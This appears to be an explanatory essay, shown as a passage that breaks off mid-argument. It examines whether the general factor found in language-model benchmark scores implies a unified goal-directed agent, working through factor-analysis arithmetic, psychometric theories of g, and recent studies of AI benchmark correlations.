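# Does a general factor in AI benchmark scores imply a unified goal-directed agent?

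## Correlated test scores and the step to a single agent

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are scored, fixed sets of tasks such as school mathematics problems, programming exercises, or multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. A model that does better than most at mathematics usually also does better than most at programming and law, so a single number for each model can summarize much of a long table of results. That number measures the model's position on a general factor, the single dimension that accounts for the most shared variation in scores across a set of tests.

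Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and still disagree about what it means. The disagreement matters further for AI because, if one faculty lies behind all the scores and grows with each generation of models, it can easily be pictured as a mind with aims of its own. Such a mind would be a unified agent, which here means a system with one stable set of goals that explains its behaviour well across situations. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about systems of this kind. A model might be a unified agent for reasons unconnected with its benchmark scores, so the question here is only whether the correlations between scores are evidence that it is one.

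### Spearman's schoolboys

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To calculate it, one standardises each set, shifting and rescaling the scores so that their average is 0 and their variance (a measure of spread) is 1. One then multiplies each individual's two standardised scores and averages the products. Two tests correlate at 1 when the same people do well on both, by the same margins. Unrelated tests correlate at about 0, and a negative correlation means that people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

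The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, applied this measure to pupils at a preparatory school. He had their places in class for four subjects, a ranking of their musical talent, and his own measurements of how finely they could tell two musical pitches apart. For the 22 boys who took music lessons he obtained these correlations:

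| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. Some of the correlations are surprising, such as musical talent correlating more strongly with skill in classics than with an ear for pitch. Spearman also saw that the subjects ranked in almost the same order in every row and column, with classics at the top. He reasoned that this order would arise if each ability combined one element common to them all with another specific to that ability.

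His conclusion was more cautious than its later reputation suggests. He wrote that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", but put off discussing what it was. The common element later became known as *g*, which below refers only to the general factor in human scores.

Researchers apply the method to AI by substituting models for the boys and benchmarks for the school subjects. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this, and defines a positive manifold for models as a psychologist would, by the sign of every pairwise correlation.

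### How a general factor is calculated

Suppose a group of models has taken five benchmarks, and the scores on every pair of benchmarks correlate at 0.8. The correlation matrix is a five-by-five table of these correlations. Its five diagonal entries are 1, because each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself, and the other twenty are 0.8.

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the five standardised scores that spreads the models out as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise one could make the spread as large as one liked by choosing bigger weights.) The five benchmarks in this example are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√5 or about 0.447 each. To get the variance of the weighted sum, one multiplies every entry in the matrix by the weight for its row and the weight for its column, and adds up the results. Each pair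 of weights multiplies to 1/5, which gives

(5 × 1 + 20 × 0.8) / 5 = 21 / 5 = 4.2.

The weighted sum is the first principal component, the list of weights is the first eigenvector of the matrix, and the variance of 4.2 is the first eigenvalue. Five standardised tests have a total variance of 5, so the component accounts for 4.2/5, or 84%, of the variation in scores. The other four components, which are uncorrelated with the first and with one another, account for the remaining 0.8, with a variance of 0.2 each.

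If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, which here is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula comes close when they are similar. The correlations in Spearman's table average 0.61. The formula gives 4.07 out of 6, and a full calculation gives 4.10, or 68% of the variance. For five actual benchmarks and 19 models, Krakauer obtained a first eigenvalue of 4.50, or 90%.

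The first component also accounts for a large share of the variance when correlations are much weaker. If five tests all correlate at 0.4, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the first component accounts for 52% of the variance. Yet any two of these tests share only 16% of their variance (0.4 squared). Even if the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 20%, because the five components would have equal shares.

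A loading measures how strongly a test is related to the factor. Papers report this same relationship on two different scales, which can mislead a reader who compares loadings across papers. Some give the weights in the eigenvector, about 0.45 each in the example. Others give the correlation between the test and the component, which is the weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, about 0.92 here.

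Everything so far is principal component analysis, and a principal component is simply a sum of observed scores. Factor analysis runs in the other direction. It starts from an unobserved factor *f* and treats the standardised score on each test *j* as

score on test *j* = *λⱼf* + *uⱼ*,

where *λⱼ* is the loading and *uⱼ* is whatever belongs to that test alone, luck included. If one factor is enough, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. When all the correlations are 0.8, each loading is √0.8, or 0.89, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance, against 84% for the component. When they are all 0.4 the factor accounts for 40%, against 52%. The component comes out larger because it absorbs some of the variation peculiar to single tests, and the gap widens as correlations weaken. A percentage from one method is therefore not directly comparable with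 a percentage from the other.

Another merit of factor analysis is that data can contradict its model. If a single factor explains the correlations between tests, no two tests should remain correlated after controlling for it. Spearman's early data passed or nearly passed this check. Larger and more varied sets of tests failed it, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Psychologists responded by adding group factors, each shared by only some of the tests.

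Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. Eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average 1, and an old rule of thumb keeps every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds that average. But random numbers also yield eigenvalues above the average, as the British Psychological Society's article *Finding the magic number* explains. Parallel analysis corrects for this by generating many tables of random scores with as many models and tests as the real one and calculating the eigenvalues of each. A real factor is kept only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the random eigenvalues of the same rank. The correction matters most in small samples, where chance correlations are large. With 156 language models and ten benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor passed parallel analysis and accounted for 75% of the variance.

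Parallel analysis compares the real scores with scores that have no true correlations. It can show that a factor is too strong to be due to chance and that one dimension is enough to describe the data. However, it cannot distinguish one cause from many overlapping causes, because either would produce correlations much stronger than chance would.

### A summary of scores, or a cause of them

The central point of Shalizi's polemic against *g* is algebraic. If all the variables in a set correlate positively with each other, they must all load positively on a leading factor. A general factor is therefore not a separate discovery from these positive correlations, known as the positive manifold. To show how large such a factor can be, Shalizi generated a thousand matrices of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor described 47% of the variance. The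 general factor in human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40 to 50%, according to figures cited in Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023).

The simulation is a weaker objection when the factor is as large as it is in AI scores. Its results varied by about eight percentage points around their average, and shares of 75% or 90% are far above that range. But the algebraic point still applies to a larger share. The 84% in the worked example only restates a correlation of 0.8 among five tests and doesn't explain why the tests correlate. The correlations still need an explanation, and Shalizi's argument takes them as given.

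Psychologists therefore distinguish *g* as a statistical quantity, which researchers extract from a table of scores, from *g* as a cause, something in the brain or mind that produces the correlations. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, call these psychometric and theoretical *g* and complain that intelligence test researchers routinely conflate them. In their account, the positive manifold is the primary fact, and general intelligence is one interpretation of it. They compare psychometric *g* to a car's horsepower, which is real and measurable but results from fuel, ignition, exhaust, cooling and other systems working together, and is not a separate part of the car.

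Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, describe the same distinction by the direction of cause. A reflective variable causes test performance, as a fever causes readings on several thermometers, while a formative variable results from it, as a price index results from prices. In most statistical models of intelligence, *g* is reflective, with arrows running from the factor to the tests. The researcher assumes this direction when choosing the model. A good fit shows that the scores are compatible with a common cause, but other causal arrangements may fit equally well.

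The usefulness of *g* does not settle the matter. Scores on *g* predict school results, job performance, income and even health, as Conway and colleagues acknowledge while rejecting the idea that it is a single ability. Horsepower is a fair guide to a car's speed. A general factor in benchmark scores could likewise be an excellent guide to how a new model will perform on an untried task, whichever of the two senses applied.

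### From scores to agent in four premises

The inference from correlated scores to a unified agent needs at least four premises:

1. The scores of different models on different benchmarks share one strong factor.
2. That factor is the trace of one faculty, a common cause that raises or lowers all of a model's scores together.
3. Differences between models reveal the make-up of each model, so that the faculty which separates strong models from weak ones is also what does the work inside any one of them.
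4. A general faculty brings goal-directed agency with it, including consistent goals and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge).

Each of them can be false even if all those before it are true.

A positive manifold guarantees a first factor, but other factors may also be important. Suppose six benchmarks form two blocks of three, with correlations of 0.8 within each block and 0.2 between the blocks. The first eigenvalue is 3.2, or 53% of the variance. The second is 2.0, or 33%, and it separates models that do relatively better on one block from models that do relatively better on the other. Six benchmarks that all correlated at 0.44 would have the same first eigenvalue but no important second factor. Something similar to the two-block case has occurred in practice. *Quantifying construct validity in large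 language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 language models in which tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, but the researchers still settled on several factors, including one tied to plain language modelling tasks such as completing sentences.

The result also depends on which models and benchmarks are used. A sample that runs from very weak models to very strong ones will show higher correlations than a sample of models with similar ability, because the large differences in ability affect scores on every benchmark. Using similar benchmarks also raises the correlations, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated the factor they found in language models, which accounted for 66% of the variance.

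A single strong factor in test scores need not come from a single faculty. In the 1910s, Godfrey Thomson, Spearman's main opponent, showed that tests will correlate if each draws on a large sample of independent mental elements and the samples overlap, even if no element is common to all the tests. Later simulations, which Conway and colleagues review, confirm that this model and a model with a single *g* can each account for a positive manifold (positive correlations among all the tests), so the scores alone can't show which model is correct.

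With AI, the scores may also have a real common cause that is not a faculty within the model. Krakauer points out that benchmark scores could rise together because developers design each model to improve on the last and train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. A model's release date might then predict all its scores, much as a school's wealth predicts its pupils' results in every subject.

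Correlations depend on how individuals differ, so a trait that all of them share equally has no effect. Suppose every model in a sample had the same machinery for forming and pursuing goals, and the models differed only in how well they reasoned. The correlation matrix would be the same if each model kept its reasoning ability but lacked that machinery. In both cases one faculty could explain every difference in scores, so the second premise would hold, but the scores would not show whether the models had the machinery that matters for agency.

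Psychologists have argued over the human version of this step for decades. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) accept that an unobserved variable such as *g* may cause differences between people, but deny that a model of those differences applies to the individual person. They argue that a researcher must explicitly represent the processes within a person to draw conclusions about that person. Weinberger has objected that any variable that is a cause must be a cause within the subject. In a reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits the objection with showing how strong these models' assumptions are. The third premise therefore has defenders, or at least a possible defence, but it needs an argument beyond the scores.

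There is also evidence that the two levels can differ in practice. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020) followed 101 young adults who performed nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The general factor was much less prominent in the changes in each person's scores over time than in the differences between people, and the pattern varied from person to person.

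Even if one general faculty were behind each model's performance on every task, benchmarks would still be measuring capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. Goal-directedness is a propensity, the tendency to use available capabilities and resources to achieve a goal. In most benchmarks, the test-maker chooses the goal, states it in the question and marks the answer. A high score shows that the model can pursue a goal it is given. The model could still have a new goal for each request, or no goal that lasts beyond the answer.

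The separation is less clean than this suggests. Some benchmarks include long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large piece of software, that require a model to plan, notice when the plan is failing, and keep pursuing its aim over many steps. An ability general enough to do well on these tasks might already include part of what people mean by agency. But a model can persist within one task without having the same goals across tasks, and it can do both without knowing that it is a model or being able to tell a test from real use. The fourth premise therefore combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. A more capable model might pursue its assigned goals more fully without having more consistent preferences than a weaker one, or it might know a great deal about its own situation without wanting anything in particular.

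## General factors found in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have tested the first premise, that one factor explains much of the variation in benchmark scores, on samples ranging from eight models to more than a thousand. They nearly always find a leading factor, but its share of the variance ranges from about a quarter to 95%. Much of that range comes from the choice of models and tests, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which were used.

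### Intelligence or achievement

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, an early study, Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Ilić kept 22 tests, 19 of which were subject papers from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU. The average correlation between tests was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. When Ilić calculated a general factor from each of two random, non-overlapping sets of ten tests, the models' scores on the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. Parallel analysis suggested keeping a second factor, but Ilić dropped it because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and was the main factor for only one test.

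The 2024 journal version, which Ilić wrote with the psychologist Gilles Gignac, is more careful. Many models on the leaderboard are slightly altered copies of others, so Ilić and Gignac kept only 591 of the 3,862 then listed. They arranged the questions into 12 tests of mathematics, reasoning, reading and knowledge. All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. A statistical model with only that factor did not fit the data well, so they accepted one that also has a weaker group factor for reading and knowledge, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests.

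They also report a coefficient called omega hierarchical, which measures how well a total score reflects the general factor. Add up each model's standardised scores on all the tests. Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in that total that comes from the general factor:

ω = (sum of the loadings)² / variance of the total.

If five tests all correlate at 0.8, each has a loading of 0.894 on the general factor. The loadings add up to 4.47, and the square of that sum, 20, is the variance that the factor contributes to the total score. The total score's variance is the sum of the entries in the correlation matrix, 5 + 20 × 0.8 = 21. Omega is therefore 20/21, or 0.95, although the factor accounts for only 80% of the variance in the individual tests. Omega is higher because influences specific to single tests partly cancel out when the scores are added. For the same reason, omega rises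 with the number of tests, and twenty tests that correlate at only 0.4 would reach 0.93. Ilić and Gignac obtained 0.94, compared with values in the middle to high 0.80s for human test batteries. A model's total score is therefore an excellent measure of its position on the factor, but a high omega doesn't mean that the factor dominates each test.

The average correlation of 0.73 is also well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human tests, partly because human scores are noisier. People tire and can't answer hundreds of questions per test, so their scores contain more random error, which weakens correlations. Ilić and Gignac report a median reliability (the share of variance that is not random error) of 0.97 for their AI tests, and estimate 0.75 to 0.80 in practice for the parts of a standard human intelligence test. Dividing the correlations by these reliabilities roughly corrects for the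 noise, giving about 0.75 for models and 0.61 for people, which shrinks the gap by nearly half. The 0.97 reflects only inconsistency between questions in the same test, not other sources of noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and warn that its scores are so noisy that it is unclear when a difference in rank reflects a real difference in capability.

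Ilić first called the factor general intelligence. In their joint paper, Ilić and Gignac call it "artificial general ability". They ask in the title whether the correlations indicate intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has learned, as in a school examination, and they leave the question open. They changed the name partly because the range of tests was narrow, with none covering spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. A test of intelligence also needs unfamiliar problems, and it is hard to know what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Gignac and another co-author had already argued elsewhere that the evidence for achievement may be stronger. The first premise doesn't depend on the answer, because achievements can share a strong factor too.

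### Epoch AI and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects scores for more prominent models, including those that companies do not release for download. It uses rank correlations, which compare the models' order on two benchmarks and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics benchmark therefore predicts a model's rank in coding nearly as well as another coding benchmark does.

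In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to a broader collection of its data. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks listed and captured about half the variance. If every pair of benchmarks had correlated at 0.73, the first component would have captured about three quarters. The two analyses used different benchmarks, measures of correlation and ways of handling missing scores, and these choices alone can evidently change the result substantially.

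A second component was of borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness", and takes it as slight evidence that developers must work on different skills separately. The component might not appear in a new sample, but its link to developers makes it more credible than an arbitrary mixture of benchmarks would be.

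### Tasks unlike the usual benchmarks

A general factor should also account for scores on tests that weren't used to find it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a factor that explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. It also introduced three tasks adapted from tests for people. In the first, the model works out the missing cell in a grid of patterns. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without going back to boxes it has ruled out. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning.

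The new tasks were not part of the factor analysis, because the researchers gave them to only ten models. Across those ten models, the average score on the new tasks correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 ordinary benchmarks. Average scores on the new tasks therefore seem to follow the general factor, though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

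The image version of the grid puzzles was an exception, with scores that correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns, for the six models that had taken both. These correlations and the negative weights on vision tests in Epoch AI's second component could be signs of a group factor for visual reasoning. But the samples are too small to settle the question, since a correlation of 0.09 among ten models is compatible with true values up to about 0.7. Most of the benchmarks in the larger analyses consist of text, so the evidence for a general factor is mainly about text tasks.

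*AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six domains of creativity and also found a single strong factor, which accounted for 81.5% of the variance. A single factor remained after the researchers removed the variance predicted by a test of letter-string analogies, their measure of reasoning. They conclude that creativity involves more than reasoning. They may be right, but one test measures general ability imperfectly, so removing the variance it predicts would still leave much of a general factor in place.

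### The rise and fall of a factor

Krakauer asked whether the factor changes as models develop. The 90% in his main result came from 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Later models do better on all of these, so he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. With the trend removed, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. A model that scores above the trend on one benchmark therefore tends to do so on the others, which the passage of time can't explain.

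The fall in the paper's title comes mainly from splitting the models into periods. For the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond, Krakauer obtained these results:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

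Developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in the final period. Krakauer suggests that these models added a second dimension, but acknowledges that four models are too few for parallel analysis. Random scores for four models on four tests with no true correlation between them would produce much the same result, with the first component accounting for about 60% of the variance on average.

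Krakauer has better evidence for an earlier, smaller decline. With all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among seven models in the second period to 77% among seven in the third. He attributes this to real divergence, since models released within a few months of each other have almost no time trend to inflate their correlations. This doesn't rule out chance. In the table, the average correlation falls from 0.90 with eight models to 0.73 with seven, and two individual correlations could easily differ that much by chance in samples this small.

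### Why the remaining correlations were negative

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. He subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that, without the general factor, ability in one area trades off against ability in another.

The average is no evidence for this, because the subtraction itself forces it to be negative. Suppose *k* tests have equal weights on the first component. The component is then the sum of the standardised scores divided by √*k*, so removing it removes everything about the sum. For each model, the remainders on the *k* tests must add up to zero, and a model with a positive remainder on one test must have negative remainders elsewhere. If each remainder has variance *v* and the average covariance between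 two of them is *c*, then the variance of their sum is

*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c* = 0,

which gives *c*/*v* = −1/(*k* − 1). For five tests the average correlation has to be −0.25. Krakauer's weights are between 0.44 and 0.46, almost exactly equal, and his average of −0.24 is almost exactly the forced value.

This can be misleading. For example, if five tests all correlate with one another at 0.8, a single common factor fits them perfectly and there is no specialisation. Subtracting the first principal component takes 0.84 from every entry in the correlation matrix, which leaves variances of 0.16 and covariances of −0.04. All ten correlations between the tests are then −0.25. Subtracting the common factor found by factor analysis would remove only the variation the tests share, so all ten correlations would be zero.

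Correlations between particular pairs may still be meaningful when they are far from −0.25. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. Krakauer reads this as a division between hard reasoning and routine execution. The negative correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond was stable, at −0.74 in the second period and −0.77 in the third, but the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 to +0.13. All these figures describe only the variance that the first component left unexplained, which was 10% of the total in the full sample, about 8% in the second period and about 23% in the third. Parallel analysis did not find a second component larger than chance in any of the three. Two group factors are a reasonable hypothesis to test on more models. A trade-off is a stronger claim, and the original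 scores contradict it in the plain sense, because models that did better on one benchmark did better on all the others.

### What inflates the factor

A wide range of release dates can by itself produce a strong general factor. Imagine two equally large generations of models. Within each generation, scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but the newer generation averages 4 points higher on every benchmark. The gap between generations adds a variance of 4 to each benchmark's variance of 1, and all the benchmarks share this added variance. Any two benchmarks will then correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, even though a model's score on one doesn't help predict how it compares with others of its generation on another.

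Real collections of scores differ greatly in the range of model release dates they cover. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024. The first is bound to correlate more strongly with other benchmarks that span many years. However, subtracting the trend over time removes real differences in ability along with anything spurious, because later models really are better. The adjusted figure measures only how far models' general ability differs from what their release dates would predict.

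A strong general factor can also arise because the tests are similar. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the first component accounted for 95% of the variance among ten models on 23 tasks, all from cybersecurity. A factor found within one field may reflect only skill in that field. Ilić's first analysis had the same problem because it used 19 test papers from one examination. Ilić and Gignac merged such papers into broader tests, but the three knowledge tests still correlated at 0.98 or 0.99.

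The apparent strength of a general factor also depends on the size of the tests. *BenchScope* (2026) treated each task within a benchmark as a separate test. The first component accounted for 50.5% of the variance in SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software, but only 16.5% in the programming test BigCodeBench. Success on a single task depends heavily on luck and on the details of that task. Averaging hundreds of tasks into one score cancels most of these effects, so correlations between whole benchmarks are much higher. In BigCodeBench, only the first two components reappeared when the researchers changed which models they included, which is a reason to be cautious about naming small factors.

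Researchers can either drop models with missing scores or estimate those scores, and both methods have drawbacks. Krakauer kept only models with complete records, which reduced his sample from 39 to 19. This favoured models from the middle of the period, since many early models had not been tested on the newer benchmarks and developers no longer report scores on the older ones. Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. A model with high scores on some benchmarks tends to receive high estimates for the others, so this method assumes some of the correlation that the analysis is meant to measure.

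A hundred variants of one model add little more information than the original does, so counting them separately makes a result look far more certain than it is. Including them doesn't necessarily make the general factor look stronger, and many variants of similar ability can even weaken it, because small quirks then account for more of the differences between models' scores.

### Benchmarks for agents

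Most of these studies used tests in which a model answers a question and stops. Since mid-2026, several researchers have added agentic benchmarks, in which a model acts over many steps by running commands, operating other software or dealing with a simulated customer. These tests come closer to what people mean by agency, so it matters whether scores on them reflect the same general factor.

The most thorough analysis is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses public leaderboard data from 6 July 2026. The analysis covers 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or require using tools over several steps. Zhu found complete scores for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning-length setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. The four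 work-like benchmarks correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor, both before and after Zhu removed the effect of release date. These results are also the best evidence that the factor did not collapse after 2024, although Zhu used different benchmarks from Krakauer.

Zhu also extracted three factors to see how much the first one depended on date. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the three explained together, and 59.6% after the adjustment for date. These shares exclude variance specific to single tests, so they aren't comparable with the 79%. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Merging the different settings of each model into one row raised the unadjusted share to 90%, so duplicates had not inflated it. Zhu based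 the date adjustment on *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, in which removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between reasoning tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Zhu also tested whether one factor is enough for prediction by hiding each work-like benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This improvement was small but statistically reliable with the linear methods that predicted best, though with other methods the average did better. The three factors also predicted scores better than the average on most of the academic benchmarks. The scores therefore have some structure beyond the general factor, but it does not distinguish agentic work from academic benchmarks.

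The number of factors a study reports depends partly on its rule for keeping them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors, using rules that Zhu notes are more lenient than parallel analysis. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) has separate axes for agentic capabilities, fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and older question-and-answer tests. These results are compatible with a strong general factor, because separate factors can correlate closely. Two of the correlations between Zhu's three factors were about 0.7.

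Agentic scores depend partly on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results of its actions. Ordinary tests largely lack this source of variation. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models on 54 benchmarks in the same harness, and the first component accounted for 74% of the variance. When results from the developers' own harnesses were added, that share fell and a second dimension appeared that reflected the harness. Differences between agents' scores can therefore come partly from the harness rather than the model.

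The factor was much weaker in *Messier* (2026), which combined results from many agent benchmarks. Among 55 models with scores in five groups of benchmarks, the first component accounted for 55% of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. When the analysis used ranks on individual benchmarks instead of group scores, the first component accounted for only 25% to 34%. The data for this second analysis were sparse, and included models with results on as few as two benchmarks. A model's rank also depends on which other models were tested, so its ranks can differ between benchmarks even when its ability does not. These limitations probably explain some of the contrast with Zhu's complete table, but perhaps not all of it. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) scored separate operations in an agent's work, such as planning, choosing actions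 and recovering from errors. Ordinary benchmark scores predicted only part of the variation in these operations, and some models were consistently better or worse at particular ones than their benchmark scores implied.

Correlations weaken further when a benchmark measures how a model chooses to behave. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety benchmarks for agents, which test, for example, whether a model refuses a harmful task or resists instructions hidden in a document. The median correlation between the benchmarks was 0.22, and in an analysis of ranks no factor passed parallel analysis. Two measures of ordinary capability and some of the safety scores loaded on the first component in the opposite direction from safety on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests, so the component was not general in the usual sense.

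## Four explanations of the general factor in human intelligence

The correlations between benchmark scores are strong enough to support the first premise. The second premise concerns where the general factor comes from, and psychologists have four main explanations of the one in human scores. Spearman proposed a common cause. In Thomson's bonds model, tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of independent elements. According to mutualism, separate abilities help each other develop. Process overlap theory holds that many different tests need the same few general processes, and that a weakness in these processes limits scores on all of them. Of the four, only Spearman's explanation would mean that *g* reflects a single faculty.

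### A common cause

Spearman suggested that people differ in a general supply of mental energy. In the factor model, this energy would be the unobserved factor *f*, and people with more of it would tend to do better on every test. The mathematics would be the same if *f* were something other than energy, so later psychologists kept the model and proposed other properties. Two of the best known are mental speed and the capacity of working memory, the system that holds information in mind while a person uses it (Troche, 2021). Others have proposed brain size, the brain's plasticity and the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

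Such a property could affect very different tests. A fast thinker gets through more steps of a problem before time runs out or the results of the first steps fade from memory, which would help with both arithmetic and spatial puzzles.

Twin studies provide some of the best evidence for a common cause. If one twin's vocabulary predicts the other twin's skill at spatial puzzles better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genetic differences probably affect both abilities. Researchers express the overlap as a genetic correlation, which is 1 when the genetic influences on two abilities are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Trzaskowski, Shakeshaft and Plomin report in *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities* (2013) that in twin studies this correlation exceeds 0.50 even between verbal and nonverbal tests. A natural explanation is that the genes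 affect some property that all the tests depend on.

But nobody has found this property. According to Troche, no single process correlates perfectly with *g* or fully accounts for the correlations between tests. Genetic research hasn't identified such a property either. Thousands of variants contribute to cognitive ability, and the variant with the largest known effect accounts for less than 0.05% of the differences between people, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*.

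A defender can answer that psychologists measure every candidate imperfectly, so even the true cause would fall short of a perfect correlation. A speed test with a reliability of 0.64 can't correlate above 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with anything. But researchers can largely correct for this by giving several tests of the same property and extracting what they share. *What Is IQ?* (Kovacs and Conway, 2019) reviews research in which *g*, after such corrections, is almost indistinguishable from fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Solving an unfamiliar problem is itself complicated, though, so psychologists would still have to explain why some people are better at it.

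Genetic data also allow a more direct test of whether *g* is a cause. If it is, genes and environment should affect scores on the separate tests through *g*, whereas if *g* is only a summary of those scores, they should affect the scores directly. *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective* (2025) applied this reasoning to four large samples and found support for both interpretations.

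### The bonds model

Thomson published his first alternative to Spearman's theory in 1916, using dice to simulate test scores. He later wrote of "bonds" and deliberately left open what they were. Tredoux (2025) quotes his late writing, which lists genes, pieces of information, practised skills and small habits of thought as possibilities. The theory requires only that the bonds be numerous and vary independently.

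Suppose a mind contains 100 bonds, each of which varies in strength from person to person with a variance of 1. A person's score on a test is the total strength of the bonds that the test draws on. Test A draws on a random 64 of them and test B on a random 49. On average, 49% of A's bonds will also be among B's, which makes 64 × 0.49 = 31.36 shared bonds. Only shared bonds make the scores rise and fall together, so the expected covariance is 31.36. The variances of the two scores are 64 and 49, so their standard deviations are 8 and 7, and the correlation is

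31.36 / (8 × 7) = 0.56.

For *N* bonds and tests that draw on fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them, the same steps give

*r* = *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

The number of bonds cancels out. With fractions of 0.64 and 0.49 the result is √0.3136, or 0.56. In Spearman's model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so a single factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 also gives 0.56. The loadings are simply the square roots of the fractions. The match holds for any number of tests, as two more show:

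| | A (64% of bonds) | B (49%) | C (36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (49%) | 0.56 | | |
| C (36%) | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| D (25%) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Spearman checked for a single factor by taking four tests at a time and seeing whether the correlation of A with C times that of B with D equalled the correlation of A with D times that of B with C. In this table the first product is 0.48 × 0.35 and the second is 0.40 × 0.42, and both equal 0.168. Thomson's bonds therefore pass Spearman's check for *g*.

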